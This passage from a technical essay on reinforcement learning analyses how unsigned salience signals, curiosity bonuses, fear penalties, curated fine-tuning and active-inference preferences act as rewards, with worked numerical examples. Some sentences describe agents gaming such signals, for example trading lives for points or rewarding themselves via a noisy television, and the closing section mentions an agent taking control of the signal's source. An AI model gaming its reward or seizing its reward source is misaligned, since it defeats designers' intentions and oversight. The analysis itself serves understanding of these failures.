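Now suppose the agent replays experiences in proportion to |δ|, with α = 1 and no correction. If its current estimate is V, a good outcome has an error of 1 − V and a bad one has an error of −(100 + V). The size of each error counts twice, first in how often the agent replays the experience and then in how far each replay moves the estimate. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward pulls are equal:

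0.99 × (1 − V)² = 0.01 × (100 + V)²

Taking square roots and multiplying by 10 gives

9.95 × (1 − V) = 100 + V

so V = −90.05 / 10.95, or about −8.2. At that point the disaster makes up about 9% of replays instead of 1%, and the average of the replayed outcomes is indeed 0.91 − 9.13 = −8.22.

An agent with this estimate would accept a certain loss of 5 to avoid the action, although the action loses only 0.01 on average. If the signs are reversed, so that the action loses 1 in 99% of trials and gains 100 in the rest, the estimate settles at +8.2 and the agent turns down a certain gain of 5 for a gamble worth 0.01 on average. The priority exaggerates rare extremes, both good and bad, so the direction of the bias depends on which kind of outcome is rare and extreme.

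Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved the general result. A learner that minimises its average squared error ends up with the mean. With priorities, it behaves as if it were replaying at random but minimising |δ| to the power 2 + α − αβ. Any power above 2 gives outliers more influence than they have on the mean. For the same action, different settings give these estimates:

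| Replay | α | β | Power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | any | 2 | −0.01 |
| Full priority, no correction | 1 | 0 | 3 | −8.22 |
| Schaul's α, no correction | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | −4.41 |
| Schaul's α and starting β | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.36 | −2.33 |
| Full priority, full correction | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.01 |

The original Atari agent would not have had this exact problem, because it limited every reward and every error to between −1 and 1. This reduces the effect of outliers, but it also hides how bad the disaster is. If −100 counts as −1, the action's average reward becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the agent will choose it.

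Fujimoto and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit comes from the altered average and how much from the choice of experiences. On a simulated humanoid robot, adding prioritized replay to a strong learner lowered its score from 6,438 to 5,629, while keeping random replay and changing the error function raised it to 8,266. On ten Atari games, the choice of experiences mattered more. A corrected form of prioritized replay beat the original on nine games, while the new error function with random replay did worse than the original on six.

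### Prioritized replay today

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes prioritized replay as now a standard technique for agents that learn values. The paper addresses a weakness that the correction doesn't remove. If an outcome is random, the agent's errors in predicting it stay large even when the agent knows the average well, so the agent keeps replaying experiences it can learn nothing more from.

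They showed this with five options that had the same average payment but different amounts of noise. Prioritized replay kept returning to the noisiest option and neglected the steadiest. Their alternative separates the uncertainty that learning can reduce (E) from the noise that it can't (A), and sets the priority to

½ log(1 + E/A)

With E = 1, the priority is 0.35 when A is 1 and 0.05 when A is 9. The agent estimates E and A by training ten predictors and comparing their outputs. On 57 Atari games, it had a higher median score than an otherwise identical agent that used |δ|, though the researchers ran each game only three times. The new priority is still unsigned, since it measures how much there is to learn.

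A separate model can also set the replay priorities. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to score stored experiences. On one task, the agent succeeded 20% of the time with random replay, 76% with |δ| and 100% with the model's score. On a second task, the rates were 44%, 62% and 88%, and multiplying the score by |δ| raised the last figure to 94%. Such a score may favour experiences that look like progress, so unlike |δ|, it is not necessarily neutral between good and bad outcomes.

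Replay is harder to use in language-model training because stored answers soon become outdated. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reduce an answer's priority exponentially with its age and keep the importance-sampling correction. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks. Their method beat training without replay, by 46% on a search task. Prioritized replay without the reduction for age consistently made results worse. In one version of their method, the priority is the size of the reward, so heavily rewarded and heavily penalised attempts are both replayed more often.

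Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, leave the correction out on purpose. They set each answer's priority to the absolute value of its GRPO weight, using a version of GRPO that also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one of eight answers is right, its weight is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so the right answer has seven times the priority of each wrong one. If seven are right, the one wrong answer has the higher priority. Replay therefore favors rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

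Yoo and colleagues see this imbalance as the purpose of replay, so cancelling it would make replay pointless. They limit the damage from old answers by deleting any that are more than ten training steps old and by always training on new ones as well. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points in three small models. The largest gain, from 27.8% to 29.4%, is weak evidence because it is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs with the new method (2.3 points).

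*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) gives each problem a priority and stores no answers. The model writes new answers when it returns to a problem, so the answers are not stale.

### A danger detector that becomes a penalty

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops having new experiences of it, and the old ones eventually drop out of its memory. Because a single neural network holds all the agent's value estimates, training on other situations can then overwrite what it learned about the disaster, and the agent goes back to the danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember not to.

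They reproduced the problem in a very simple game where a player on a hill earns more reward for standing higher but falls off after going too far. DQN soon learned to stop in time, but with more training it drifted into always walking uphill and fell.

Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. When a catastrophe happens, the agent puts the steps just before it into a "danger" store and the earlier steps into a "safe" store. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from each store, and the agent never discards the danger examples.

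Up to this point the fear model is only a predictor. Its errors concern whether an event will happen, and it would learn in the same way if the event were a jackpot. The direction comes from the next step, in which the agent subtracts the prediction from the target for its values:

target = r + γ max Q(next) − λF(next)

F is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ (lambda) is a constant that sets the strength of the fear. Q is the value of each action, and "max" selects the best one available. Moving one term shows what the subtraction does:

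target = [r − λF(next)] + γ max Q(next)

The bracketed term replaces the usual reward. In the hill game λ was 40, so if a player at a height of 0.9 steps into a position with a 10% predicted chance of catastrophe, the effective reward is 0.9 − 4 = −3.1. The danger detector therefore acts as a negative reward, and Lipton and colleagues call it an "auxiliary source of reward". If the minus sign were changed to a plus, the same detector would train an agent to seek danger.

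Like any reward, this penalty trains the values and, through them, the policy. The agent can reduce it by avoiding danger or by going where the fear model fails to detect danger, since an undetected danger brings no penalty until the catastrophe happens.

The fear model can also overestimate danger, for much the same reason as uncorrected replay. Suppose 1% of the agent's steps come shortly before a catastrophe, and nothing distinguishes a particular situation from the rest. Its true danger is 1%, but the fear model will output 0.5 because half of its training examples are dangerous. With the λ of 0.5 that the researchers used for Atari games, the penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.005.

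Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, learning with an accurate fear model lowers average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. The guarantee is weak when doing the task well requires working close to danger, because ε is then large.

In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. But the warning has to come early enough to be useful. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, some fear models gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so the researchers trained them to look 20 moves ahead.

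They then tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, and scores rose in all three. The agent also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* it lost them about as often as before. The researchers suggest that it had found a way to trade lives for points. Any finite penalty allows this, because the agent gains overall whenever the extra points outweigh the expected penalty.

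In another test, they replaced the fear model's penalty with a salience signal by having the agent replay its catastrophes more often. This did no better than ordinary DQN. Replay can strengthen the memory of a fall, but the fear model also penalizes the approach to the edge before the fall.

### Deciding what to store

Importance can determine both what a system keeps and what it replays. Bu and Chang (2020), in *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay*, prioritized experiences for both storage and replay, and reported better results than prioritized replay on many Atari games. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that chose which experiences to keep by their age and temporal-difference error. Schaul and colleagues noted that deleting an experience is riskier than giving it a low priority, because the agent can't recover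 it later. The stored experiences in these systems still train values, so both what the memory contains and how often each experience is replayed can bias the agent's preferences.

Surprise can also train beliefs without reward. Faraji and colleagues derived a rule that revises a learner's model of the world so that the same observation would be less surprising a second time. The rule gives more surprising observations more weight relative to what the learner already knew. A sudden change in the world therefore produces a large revision, even if the learner doesn't know how often such changes occur. They tested the rule on a simple prediction task and a maze exploration task.

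The Titans architecture, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google published in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. Most language models keep their parameters fixed while processing text, but Titans adds a small long-term memory network that continues to learn. For each piece of text, the model produces a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to remember under that label and is unrelated to reward. The memory network produces an estimate of the value from the key. Surprise here is the gradient of the error in that estimate, which measures how the error changes as the network's parameters change.

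In simplified form, the two updates are

S ← ηS − θ × gradient

M ← (1 − f)M + S

M is the memory's contents, θ sets how strongly the latest surprise counts, and f sets how much the memory forgets. S carries over part of the earlier surprise, so the memory also stores text that follows a surprising passage. Suppose the memory recalls 0.2 where the right content is 1. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, so with θ = 0.1 and no forgetting or earlier surprise, the recalled value rises by 0.16. If the memory had recalled 0.9, the value would have risen by only 0.02.

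This signal moves the memory towards the right content, so it has a direction, but neither direction is better or worse for the model. It trains a store of associations, which belongs with the predictive model. The policy changes only indirectly, because what the memory recalls affects which words the model writes next.

Language-model agents often use a simpler method, in which the model rates its own memories. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a small town with 25 residents controlled by a language model. The model rated the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. Its instructions listed brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and both a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of a 10, so the scale was unsigned.

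The program stored every memory and chose which ones an agent retrieved before acting by adding together scores for importance, recency and relevance to the current situation. Once the importance ratings of recent events added up to 150, the agent also paused to draw general conclusions from them. None of this changed the language model's parameters, but an agent that keeps retrieving memories of its break-up will behave differently from one that doesn't. Because the same model writes the ratings and chooses the actions, the agent has a great deal of influence over its own salience signal.

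### Showing the error to a human teacher

An unsigned error can be useful even when it isn't used to train the agent. When a robot keeps failing, the people teaching it often think it has learned nothing, even though its value estimates are improving. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) propose showing the teacher an "Insight" signal, the average of |δ| over the last few steps. They chose the absolute value because a pleasant surprise and a disappointment can involve equal amounts of learning.

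They tested the signal in a simulation of a cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot earned 0.5 for cleaning each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Early in training, Insight peaked at these events. The peak then moved back towards the start of the route as the values spread, much as the error moves from the juice to the light in Schultz's monkeys. This continued after the robot's behaviour had settled, so a teacher watching the signal would know that the robot was still learning.

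Vases produced the largest average signal, and it did not fade. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma but warn against taking the word literally. They also give a plainer explanation, that the robot soon avoided the vases and had few chances to correct its estimates of them, so each new collision was still a surprise.

The signal would be misleading in a noisier world. An agent that had correctly learned the average of −0.01 for the action with the rare disaster would still have an error of about 1 on most trials and about 100 on a few. Its average |δ| would stay near 2 permanently, and a teacher that used it to measure progress would count this noise as progress.

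Insight is meant to change what the teacher does and changes nothing inside the robot. But if the teacher responds with praise or correction, and the robot treats that feedback as a reward, an unsigned measure of surprise will affect the robot's policy through the teacher. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the signal or teach better with it.

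## Curiosity and weighted imitation: how a salience signal becomes a reward

Prioritised replay uses surprise to choose which memories an agent learns from, but the sign of each error still determines the direction of learning. In other designs, an unsigned signal steers the agent's actions. One design uses surprise as a reward, so the agent learns to find more of it. In another, the agent imitates its own past behaviour and gives extra weight to the events that mattered most. On average, this weighting changes the policy just as a reward would, even though the design appears to contain no reward.

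### Rewarding surprise

In many tasks, reward is so rare that an agent acting at random may never find any. A curiosity bonus gives the agent something else to learn from. The agent trains a forward model, a network that predicts what it will observe after each action, and receives a reward equal to the size of the model's error. The error has no valence, since a collapsing bridge and an opening treasure chest can be equally hard to predict. But the policy learns to increase the error, so the error functions as a reward.

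In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, including Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.* They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because it can reveal what the game rewards. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent can score well if its only reward is +1 for every moment it stays alive.

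Many of the agents still learned to play. In *Breakout*, knocking out bricks leaves patterns that are harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. A curious agent therefore hits bricks and avoids dying, and collects points as a by-product. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to show players new things as they progress.

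When curiosity and the score favoured different behaviour, the agents followed curiosity. In *Pong*, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces instead of points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator. In a few games, such as *Atlantis*, a curious agent could do worse than one that acted at random.

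### The noisy television

In the best-known problem with curiosity bonuses, a television shows white noise. Every picture is new and no model can predict the next one, so a curious agent has a reason to keep watching. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) credits the example to Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Suppose a closed room contains one of eight objects, and a television switches to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Each possibility has a probability of 1/8, so the first look at either gives a Shannon surprise of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The object stays where it is, so a second visit to the room gives no surprise. The television gives 3 bits at every press, even if the agent's model assigns each channel the right probability. If the agent's reward equals its surprise, 100 visits to the room give a total reward of 3, while 100 button presses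 give 300.

Burda and colleagues put this television in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Without the television, agents with only the maze's reward never found that room, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, though in some longer runs they eventually reached the room consistently.

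One remedy is to base the error on features that help predict the agent's own actions, since this excludes things like moving shadows. It doesn't protect an agent with a remote control, because the agent's own action changes the channel. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that is the source of the randomness can reward itself without making progress.

### Rewarding progress

A better remedy is to reward a fall in the error:

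reward = error before learning − error after learning

The room now yields a reward of 3 − 0 = 3 on the first visit and nothing afterwards. The television yields 3 − 3 = 0 once the agent has learned that the channels are random. A task that is far too hard also yields nothing, because the error never falls.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) credits this insight to Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, whose 2007 agent went wherever it expected its squared error to fall. People seem to do something similar. In experiments Gershman reviews, adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were improving. In practice, progress is hard to measure when the errors are noisy. If the average error over a few looks at a screen falls from 4 to 2 by chance, an agent may mistake the drop for learning.

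Craye, Lesort and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring to learn visual saliency*, used progress to guide a mobile robot as it learned to recognise salient parts of a scene, which here meant objects it could interact with. A depth camera picked out objects between 10 and 180 centimetres across that stood on a floor or table, and the robot used these as labels to train a model that took only colour images as input. The robot moved towards places where the model was improving fastest, while trying to keep its journeys short. This drastically reduced the time it needed to learn a reliable model. The salience labels trained only the model, and the model's improvement was the reward that trained the robot's policy.

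Progress can still be a poor reward if the agent can influence its own memory. Suppose an agent forgets what is in the room, so its error rises from 0 to 3, and then learns it again. The formula subtracts 3 for the forgetting and adds 3 for the relearning, so the agent gains nothing overall. But if the designer rewards improvements and doesn't penalize setbacks, the agent gains 3 each time it forgets and relearns.

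### Good and bad surprises

An agent can also be curious about reward itself. Gershman describes a 2020 system by Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues that trains two networks side by side. One learns from the ordinary reward, and the other is rewarded for the absolute temporal-difference error, |δ|. The second network chooses the actions during training, which sends the agent to places where its value estimates are wrong. The first network takes over after training, so the finished agent doesn't seek surprise.

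Gershman objects that rewarding |δ| can lead an agent to pursue goals that turn out worse than it expected. Suppose an agent expects 0.5 from each of two places, but one yields 0.7 and the other −0.5. The prediction errors (δ) are +0.2 and −1, so rewarding |δ| gives the agent five times as much for the second place as for the first.

This attraction fades if the outcome is always the same, because the agent soon learns to expect −0.5. With a variable outcome it can last. If a place gives a reward of −1 or −3 at random, the agent's value estimate settles at −2, and every visit still produces an error of +1 or −1. As with the noisy television, the agent keeps receiving 1 for surprise on each visit, even though the visits themselves give an average reward of −2.

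Gershman proposes that agents should choose goals by the signed error instead. If an agent adds up the discounted errors it expects on the way to a goal, the intermediate values cancel and leave

U = V − V̂

V is the true value of pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate. A maze exit worth 1 that the agent values at 0.3 has U = 0.7. Once the agent has learned the exit's value, U is 0 and the agent moves on to another goal. For the disappointing place, U is −1, so the agent avoids it.

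An agent could try to inflate U by keeping its estimates low, so that every success exceeded them. Gershman proposes mixing some ordinary value into the objective, so that an agent would do worse if it deliberately learned slowly. He also notes that an agent that declared everything rewarding would come to expect reward from everything, which would bring U to 0. These arguments are mathematical, and he acknowledges that the framework isn't yet fully developed into a practical algorithm.

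### A test for added rewards

Designers often want a bonus to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a condition that guarantees this in 1999. As *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, the best policies stay the same if the bonus has the form

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where Φ (phi), the potential, is any fixed function that gives each state a number. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down.

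Suppose an agent has ten steps in which it can either walk to a goal worth 1 or watch television. A plain bonus of 0.3 for each step of television adds up to 3, so watching becomes the best policy. Suppose instead that television has a potential of 0.3, everything else has a potential of 0, and γ is 1. The agent earns 0.3 when it sits down to watch, earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for each further step of watching, and loses 0.3 when it gets up or the ten steps end. The total is 0, so walking to the goal is still best.

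The same cancellation happens along any route. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts and the potential at the end. If the end has a potential of 0, every policy from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change their ranking. The fear penalty in the previous section doesn't have this form, which is why its designers could only limit how much it might harm the best policy.

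An ordinary curiosity bonus also fails the test, because it depends on a forward model that changes as the agent learns and so isn't a fixed function of the state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to such bonuses and showed how to convert them. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains the conversion as waiting until the last step and then subtracting all the bonuses the agent has received, so an agent that has collected 3 from the television loses 3 at the end.

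In two small grid worlds, the converted bonus kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training. The method requires tasks that end and bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) adds that an agent can't exploit such a bonus once it has converged on an optimal policy. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent partway through training, which may still spend a lot of time watching a television for the bonus before it learns that the bonus is later offset.

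### Imitating one's own disasters

A salience signal can also steer action when nobody pays it out as a reward. Suppose an agent keeps a record of what it did and trains its policy to imitate that record, so that it becomes more likely to repeat each recorded action. Its designer wants it to learn more from important events and gives those events a larger weight, w. Training then raises

L = average of w(a) × log π(a)

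where π(a) is the policy's probability of action a, and the average runs over the agent's own recent actions. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Since the agent took each action with probability π(a), the gradient of L is

∇L = Σ π(a) × w(a) × ∇log π(a)

Now treat w as a reward. The agent's average reward is J = Σ π(a) × w(a), and its gradient is Σ w(a) × ∇π(a). By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), so ∇π(a) equals π(a) × ∇log π(a). Substituting this gives

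∇J = Σ π(a) × w(a) × ∇log π(a)

An agent that imitates its own actions, with a weight on each, is doing reinforcement learning with the weight as the reward, because the two methods have the same gradient. This requires that the actions come from the current policy and that the weight is a fixed score for each action.

If every weight is the same, the changes cancel out on average, as they did for the three answers in the language-model example. The update's average effect therefore comes only from differences between the weights. Even a weight that is never negative acts like a signed one, because events with above-average weights become more likely and events with below-average weights become less likely.

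The effect can be large. Suppose an agent causes a disaster 10% of the time, and its designer weights disasters tenfold so that it will learn from them. Refitting the policy completely to the weighted record gives a new disaster rate of

(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1/1.9 = 53%

If the agent then acts with the new policy, records the results and refits again, the disaster rate rises to 92%, because each round multiplies the odds of a disaster by ten.

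| Refits | Disaster rate if the weight trains the policy | Disaster rate if it trains only the predictive model | That model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 10% | 53% |
| 2 | 92% | 10% | 53% |
| 3 | 99% | 10% | 53% |

With this weighting, the agent learns to make something happen, whether good or bad. If 10% of its actions led to disasters and another 10% to triumphs, and both had a weight of ten, each would rise to 36% after one refit and 48% after two. Uneventful actions would fall from 80% to 4% after two refits.

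The last two columns of the table show the effect of using the same weight to train only the predictive model. A model of limited size can do fairly well by concentrating on the 90% of cases that are uneventful. The extra weight pushes it to learn the signs that come before a disaster, so the agent foresees disasters better. The model overestimates how often disasters happen, for the same reason as in the fear model, but dividing the predicted odds by ten brings the estimate back to 10%. The error doesn't grow from round to round, because the model learns from actual events and the world hasn't become more dangerous.

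This training does not push the policy toward or away from disasters. Another part of the agent can use the forecast to avoid disasters or cause them, depending on that part's objective.

This separation is harder to achieve in a language model, because the same parameters predict text and determine what the model writes. If a designer trains a model on records of its own work and gives extra weight to the failures, the model becomes better at predicting those failures and more likely to repeat them. The designer can avoid directly training the model to repeat them by leaving its own words out of the training objective and keeping only the results it received. Training on those results could still affect the model's behaviour indirectly, because the parameters are shared.

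### Choosing good examples is a reward

One of the most common ways to train language models gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0. Developers collect many answers, keep the good ones and train the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning on curated data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is a loose form of reinforcement learning, though developers often describe it as an alternative.

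Their argument starts with the average reward of a new policy, measured on answers from an old one:

J = average of [π(new)/π(old)] × R

R is 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The ratio corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would give that answer. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Replacing the ratio with this smaller quantity gives

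J ≥ average of R × log π(new) + a constant

The right-hand side, apart from the constant, is the objective of ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that passed. Training on curated examples therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. When the two policies are the same, the ratio is 1 and the bound is exact. If the new policy gives an answer ten times as often as the old one, the ratio is 10, but the bound uses only 3.3 in its place. The longer training continues on the same examples, the less closely it follows the reward.

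Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. An agent that pulls each equally often gets twice as many successes from the right, so after fine-tuning on its successes it pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time. Its average reward rises from 3/4 to 5/6 and then stops. Always pulling the right lever would give 1, but the agent doesn't learn to do this because the filter discards the failures, all of which came from the left lever.

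Collecting new data would close the gap. If the agent acted with its new policy and filtered again, it would pull the right lever 4/5 of the time, then 8/9 after another round. The disaster rate grew through the same process, but here the weight favours success.

Qin and Springenberg's remedy gives more weight to kept examples that are more likely under the current policy than under the original one. In the lever example, this leads to the best policy without new data. In bigger problems the weights can become too large, so the method limits them.

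They tested it by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen worked solutions. The model solved 66.7% of the problems in the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of only three problems. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. A Google model had written the solutions, and the researchers couldn't access its probabilities, so they substituted the Qwen model's starting probabilities. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method is useful than that it follows the theory exactly. In simulated robot tasks, the method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning but didn't always match the best algorithms.

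Imitating an expert's answers also implies a reward, though an unusual one. The derivation for self-imitation still works if the weight is the expert's probability of giving an answer divided by the learner's. If the expert gives an answer half the time and the learner gives it 1% of the time, the implied reward is 50. If the learner already gives it half the time, the implied reward is 1. Training therefore pushes hardest toward the answers that the learner gives least often relative to the expert.

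Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that the reward hidden in ordinary fine-tuning may be one reason it generalises less well than reinforcement learning. Their correction multiplies each update by the learner's own probability, which reduces the 50 in the example to 0.5. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, find that this correction helps with some kinds of reasoning but is unstable on other tasks.

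*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, instead classifies fitting action labels as supervised learning, even if the robot's own policy collected them. That description is fair when, for example, a person watches the robot and labels the right action in each situation, because the outcome of the robot's attempt doesn't decide what it copies. It is less informative when someone has selected the examples by their results. In one method the survey describes, specialist robot policies learn by reinforcement and a general-purpose model then imitates them, so reward has shaped the behaviour the general model copies even though that model never receives a reward.

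For the same reason, a developer who wants to know what a fine-tuned model was rewarded for has to look at how the examples were chosen. Qin and Springenberg note that someone could use their method with adversarially curated data to produce more harmful models.

### Salience and novelty in active inference

Active inference is a theory of action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes an agent that predicts the results of its possible plans and prefers plans that lead to the outcomes it "expects" to observe, or that teach it something. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, writes the standard score for a plan in a form equivalent to

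score = average of ln p*(outcome) + expected information gain

The distribution p*, called the goal prior or prior preferences, gives a high probability to outcomes the designer wants. The information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty.

The theory defines salience as expected information about the hidden state of the world, and novelty as expected information about the fixed rules by which the world works. Looking under a cup to see how a coin landed offers salience, while tossing the coin repeatedly to find out whether it is biased offers novelty. Both are unsigned, because the agent gains as much information from bad news as from good. Both also enter the score directly, so they steer action as a curiosity bonus does.

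Whether the noisy television traps such an agent depends on how the designer writes the model. If the model treats the channels as known random noise, learning everything else leaves the screen just as unpredictable, so the information gain is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. But if the model treats the current channel as part of the hidden state, each look reveals that state and provides 3 bits of salience.

One of Kouw's experiments set salience against novelty. At a junction, an agent had time to visit either a cue that showed which of two goals held the reward on that trial or a gate whose destination it didn't know. The rewarded goal changed from trial to trial, but the gate always led to the same place, and the agent remembered what it learned about the gate.

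In each of the first 29 of 200 trials, the agent tried the gate and then had to guess between the goals, choosing correctly 34% of the time. Once it had mostly learned where the gate led, it visited the cue on every trial and always reached the right goal. An agent that knew the gate's destination from the start went straight to the cue. When Kouw erased the agent's knowledge of the gate after each trial, the agent kept trying the gate indefinitely. Novelty therefore worked like a reward for learning progress that disappeared once the agent had nothing left to learn.

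Kouw's version of active inference sets a minimum amount of expected information and calculates how much weight information needs to meet it. A weight of 1 gives the standard theory. In the gate experiment, a standard agent stopped trying the gate after 15 trials and chose correctly 95.5% of the time overall. The new agent, which gave information more weight, chose correctly 90.5% of the time.

### Are prior preferences a reward?

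Kouw contrasts active inference with reinforcement learning because, in active inference, a single objective makes the agent both explore and pursue its goals. Critics can reply that the first term of the score is an average reward, with ln p* as the reward for each outcome. Rewards can also be converted into a goal prior. The can-collecting robot from the first section earned +1 for a can, −3 for a rescue and 0 otherwise. Raising e to the power of each reward and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives a goal prior of 0.72 for a can, 0.01 for a rescue and 0.27 for neither. Taking logarithms of these probabilities returns the original rewards, each lowered by 1.33, and this shift doesn't affect the ranking of plans of equal length.

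The information term is harder to convert into a reward, because it depends on what the agent already believes as well as on what happens. Gershman points out that a designer can nearly always restore the standard framework by counting internal features such as beliefs as part of the environment's state. The agent would then earn reward for moving from an uncertain state of mind to a more certain one. This is mathematically valid, but it stretches the usual idea of reward as something that comes from outside the learner.

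Researchers in active inference also disagree about what the preferences are. In one approach, Bert de Vries and colleagues build them into the agent's model as prior beliefs. Kouw thinks desired outcomes shouldn't count as prior knowledge and would rather treat them as constraints on the agent's reasoning.

Another of Kouw's experiments used a small maze with two goals, one of which gave a reward and the other a penalty. A cue at the end of a side corridor showed which was which.

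| Agent | Visited the cue | Reached the paying goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard active inference | 0% | 45% |
| Standard, with loss-averse preferences | 100% | 99.5% |
| Kouw's version | 100% | 84% |
| Planner that ignores the value of information | 1% | 37% |

The original goal prior gave a probability of 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to nothing happening. The logarithms are about 0 for a reward and −6.9 for either of the others. Each step without a reward therefore lowered the agent's score by 6.9, while learning which goal held the reward raised it by at most ln 2, or 0.69. The standard agent skipped the cue and chose a goal without knowing which held the reward, because a loss scored no worse than waiting. Kouw's version visited the cue because it weighted information up to 1,000 times as heavily. The calculated weight reached that upper limit because no plan could supply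 the required amount of information.

When its preferences were rewritten to make a loss worse than nothing, the standard agent went to the cue on every trial, even though its knowledge of the maze hadn't changed. Prior preferences thus share the most important features of a reward. They distinguish better from worse, they decide what the agent pursues, and a careless choice of numbers produces behaviour the designer didn't want. But a reward gradually trains a policy, whereas these agents use their preferences to rescore every available plan before each move, so a corrected preference takes effect at the next decision without retraining.

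## Designs that rename or replace reward, and the alignment objections

Any system that acts has to favour some outcomes over others, so something in it must rank them, even if its designers claim that it needs no reward or equivalent. Reinforcement learning uses reward for this, active inference uses preferences, and other designers have chosen other names.

The usual objections to reward apply to that ranking too. Someone has to decide which events matter, and may decide badly. An agent can improve a measurement without improving the thing it stands for, and an agent that plans ahead may take control of whatever produces the signal. People may also check the signal less carefully if it isn't called a reward.

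### A built-in cost

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for machines that learn and plan more like animals. Wollowski (2024) quotes LeCun's aim of driving behaviour by "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards, in a summary with the same title.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the main parts of the agent. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, an actor proposes the actions, and a cost module measures the agent's "discomfort" as a single number. The agent tries to keep this number low over the long run, so the cost module determines which outcomes the agent favours.

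The module's fixed part, the intrinsic cost, scores immediate discomfort such as damage to the machine. Its trained part is a critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) calls the trained part "equivalent to a critic in RL".

The intrinsic cost is equivalent to a reward with its sign reversed. Suppose one plan brings costs of 2, 0 and 1, and another brings 1, 1 and 3. The total costs are 3 and 5, which as rewards are −3 and −5. The agent chooses the first plan whether it minimizes cost or maximizes reward. "Intrinsic" means only that the machine computes the cost itself, which a robot can also do with an ordinary reward.

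Unlike a simple reinforcement learner, this agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost, and so improve a plan before trying it. In LeCun's slides, the cost also helps train a policy that acts without planning, because the best plans become training examples for it.

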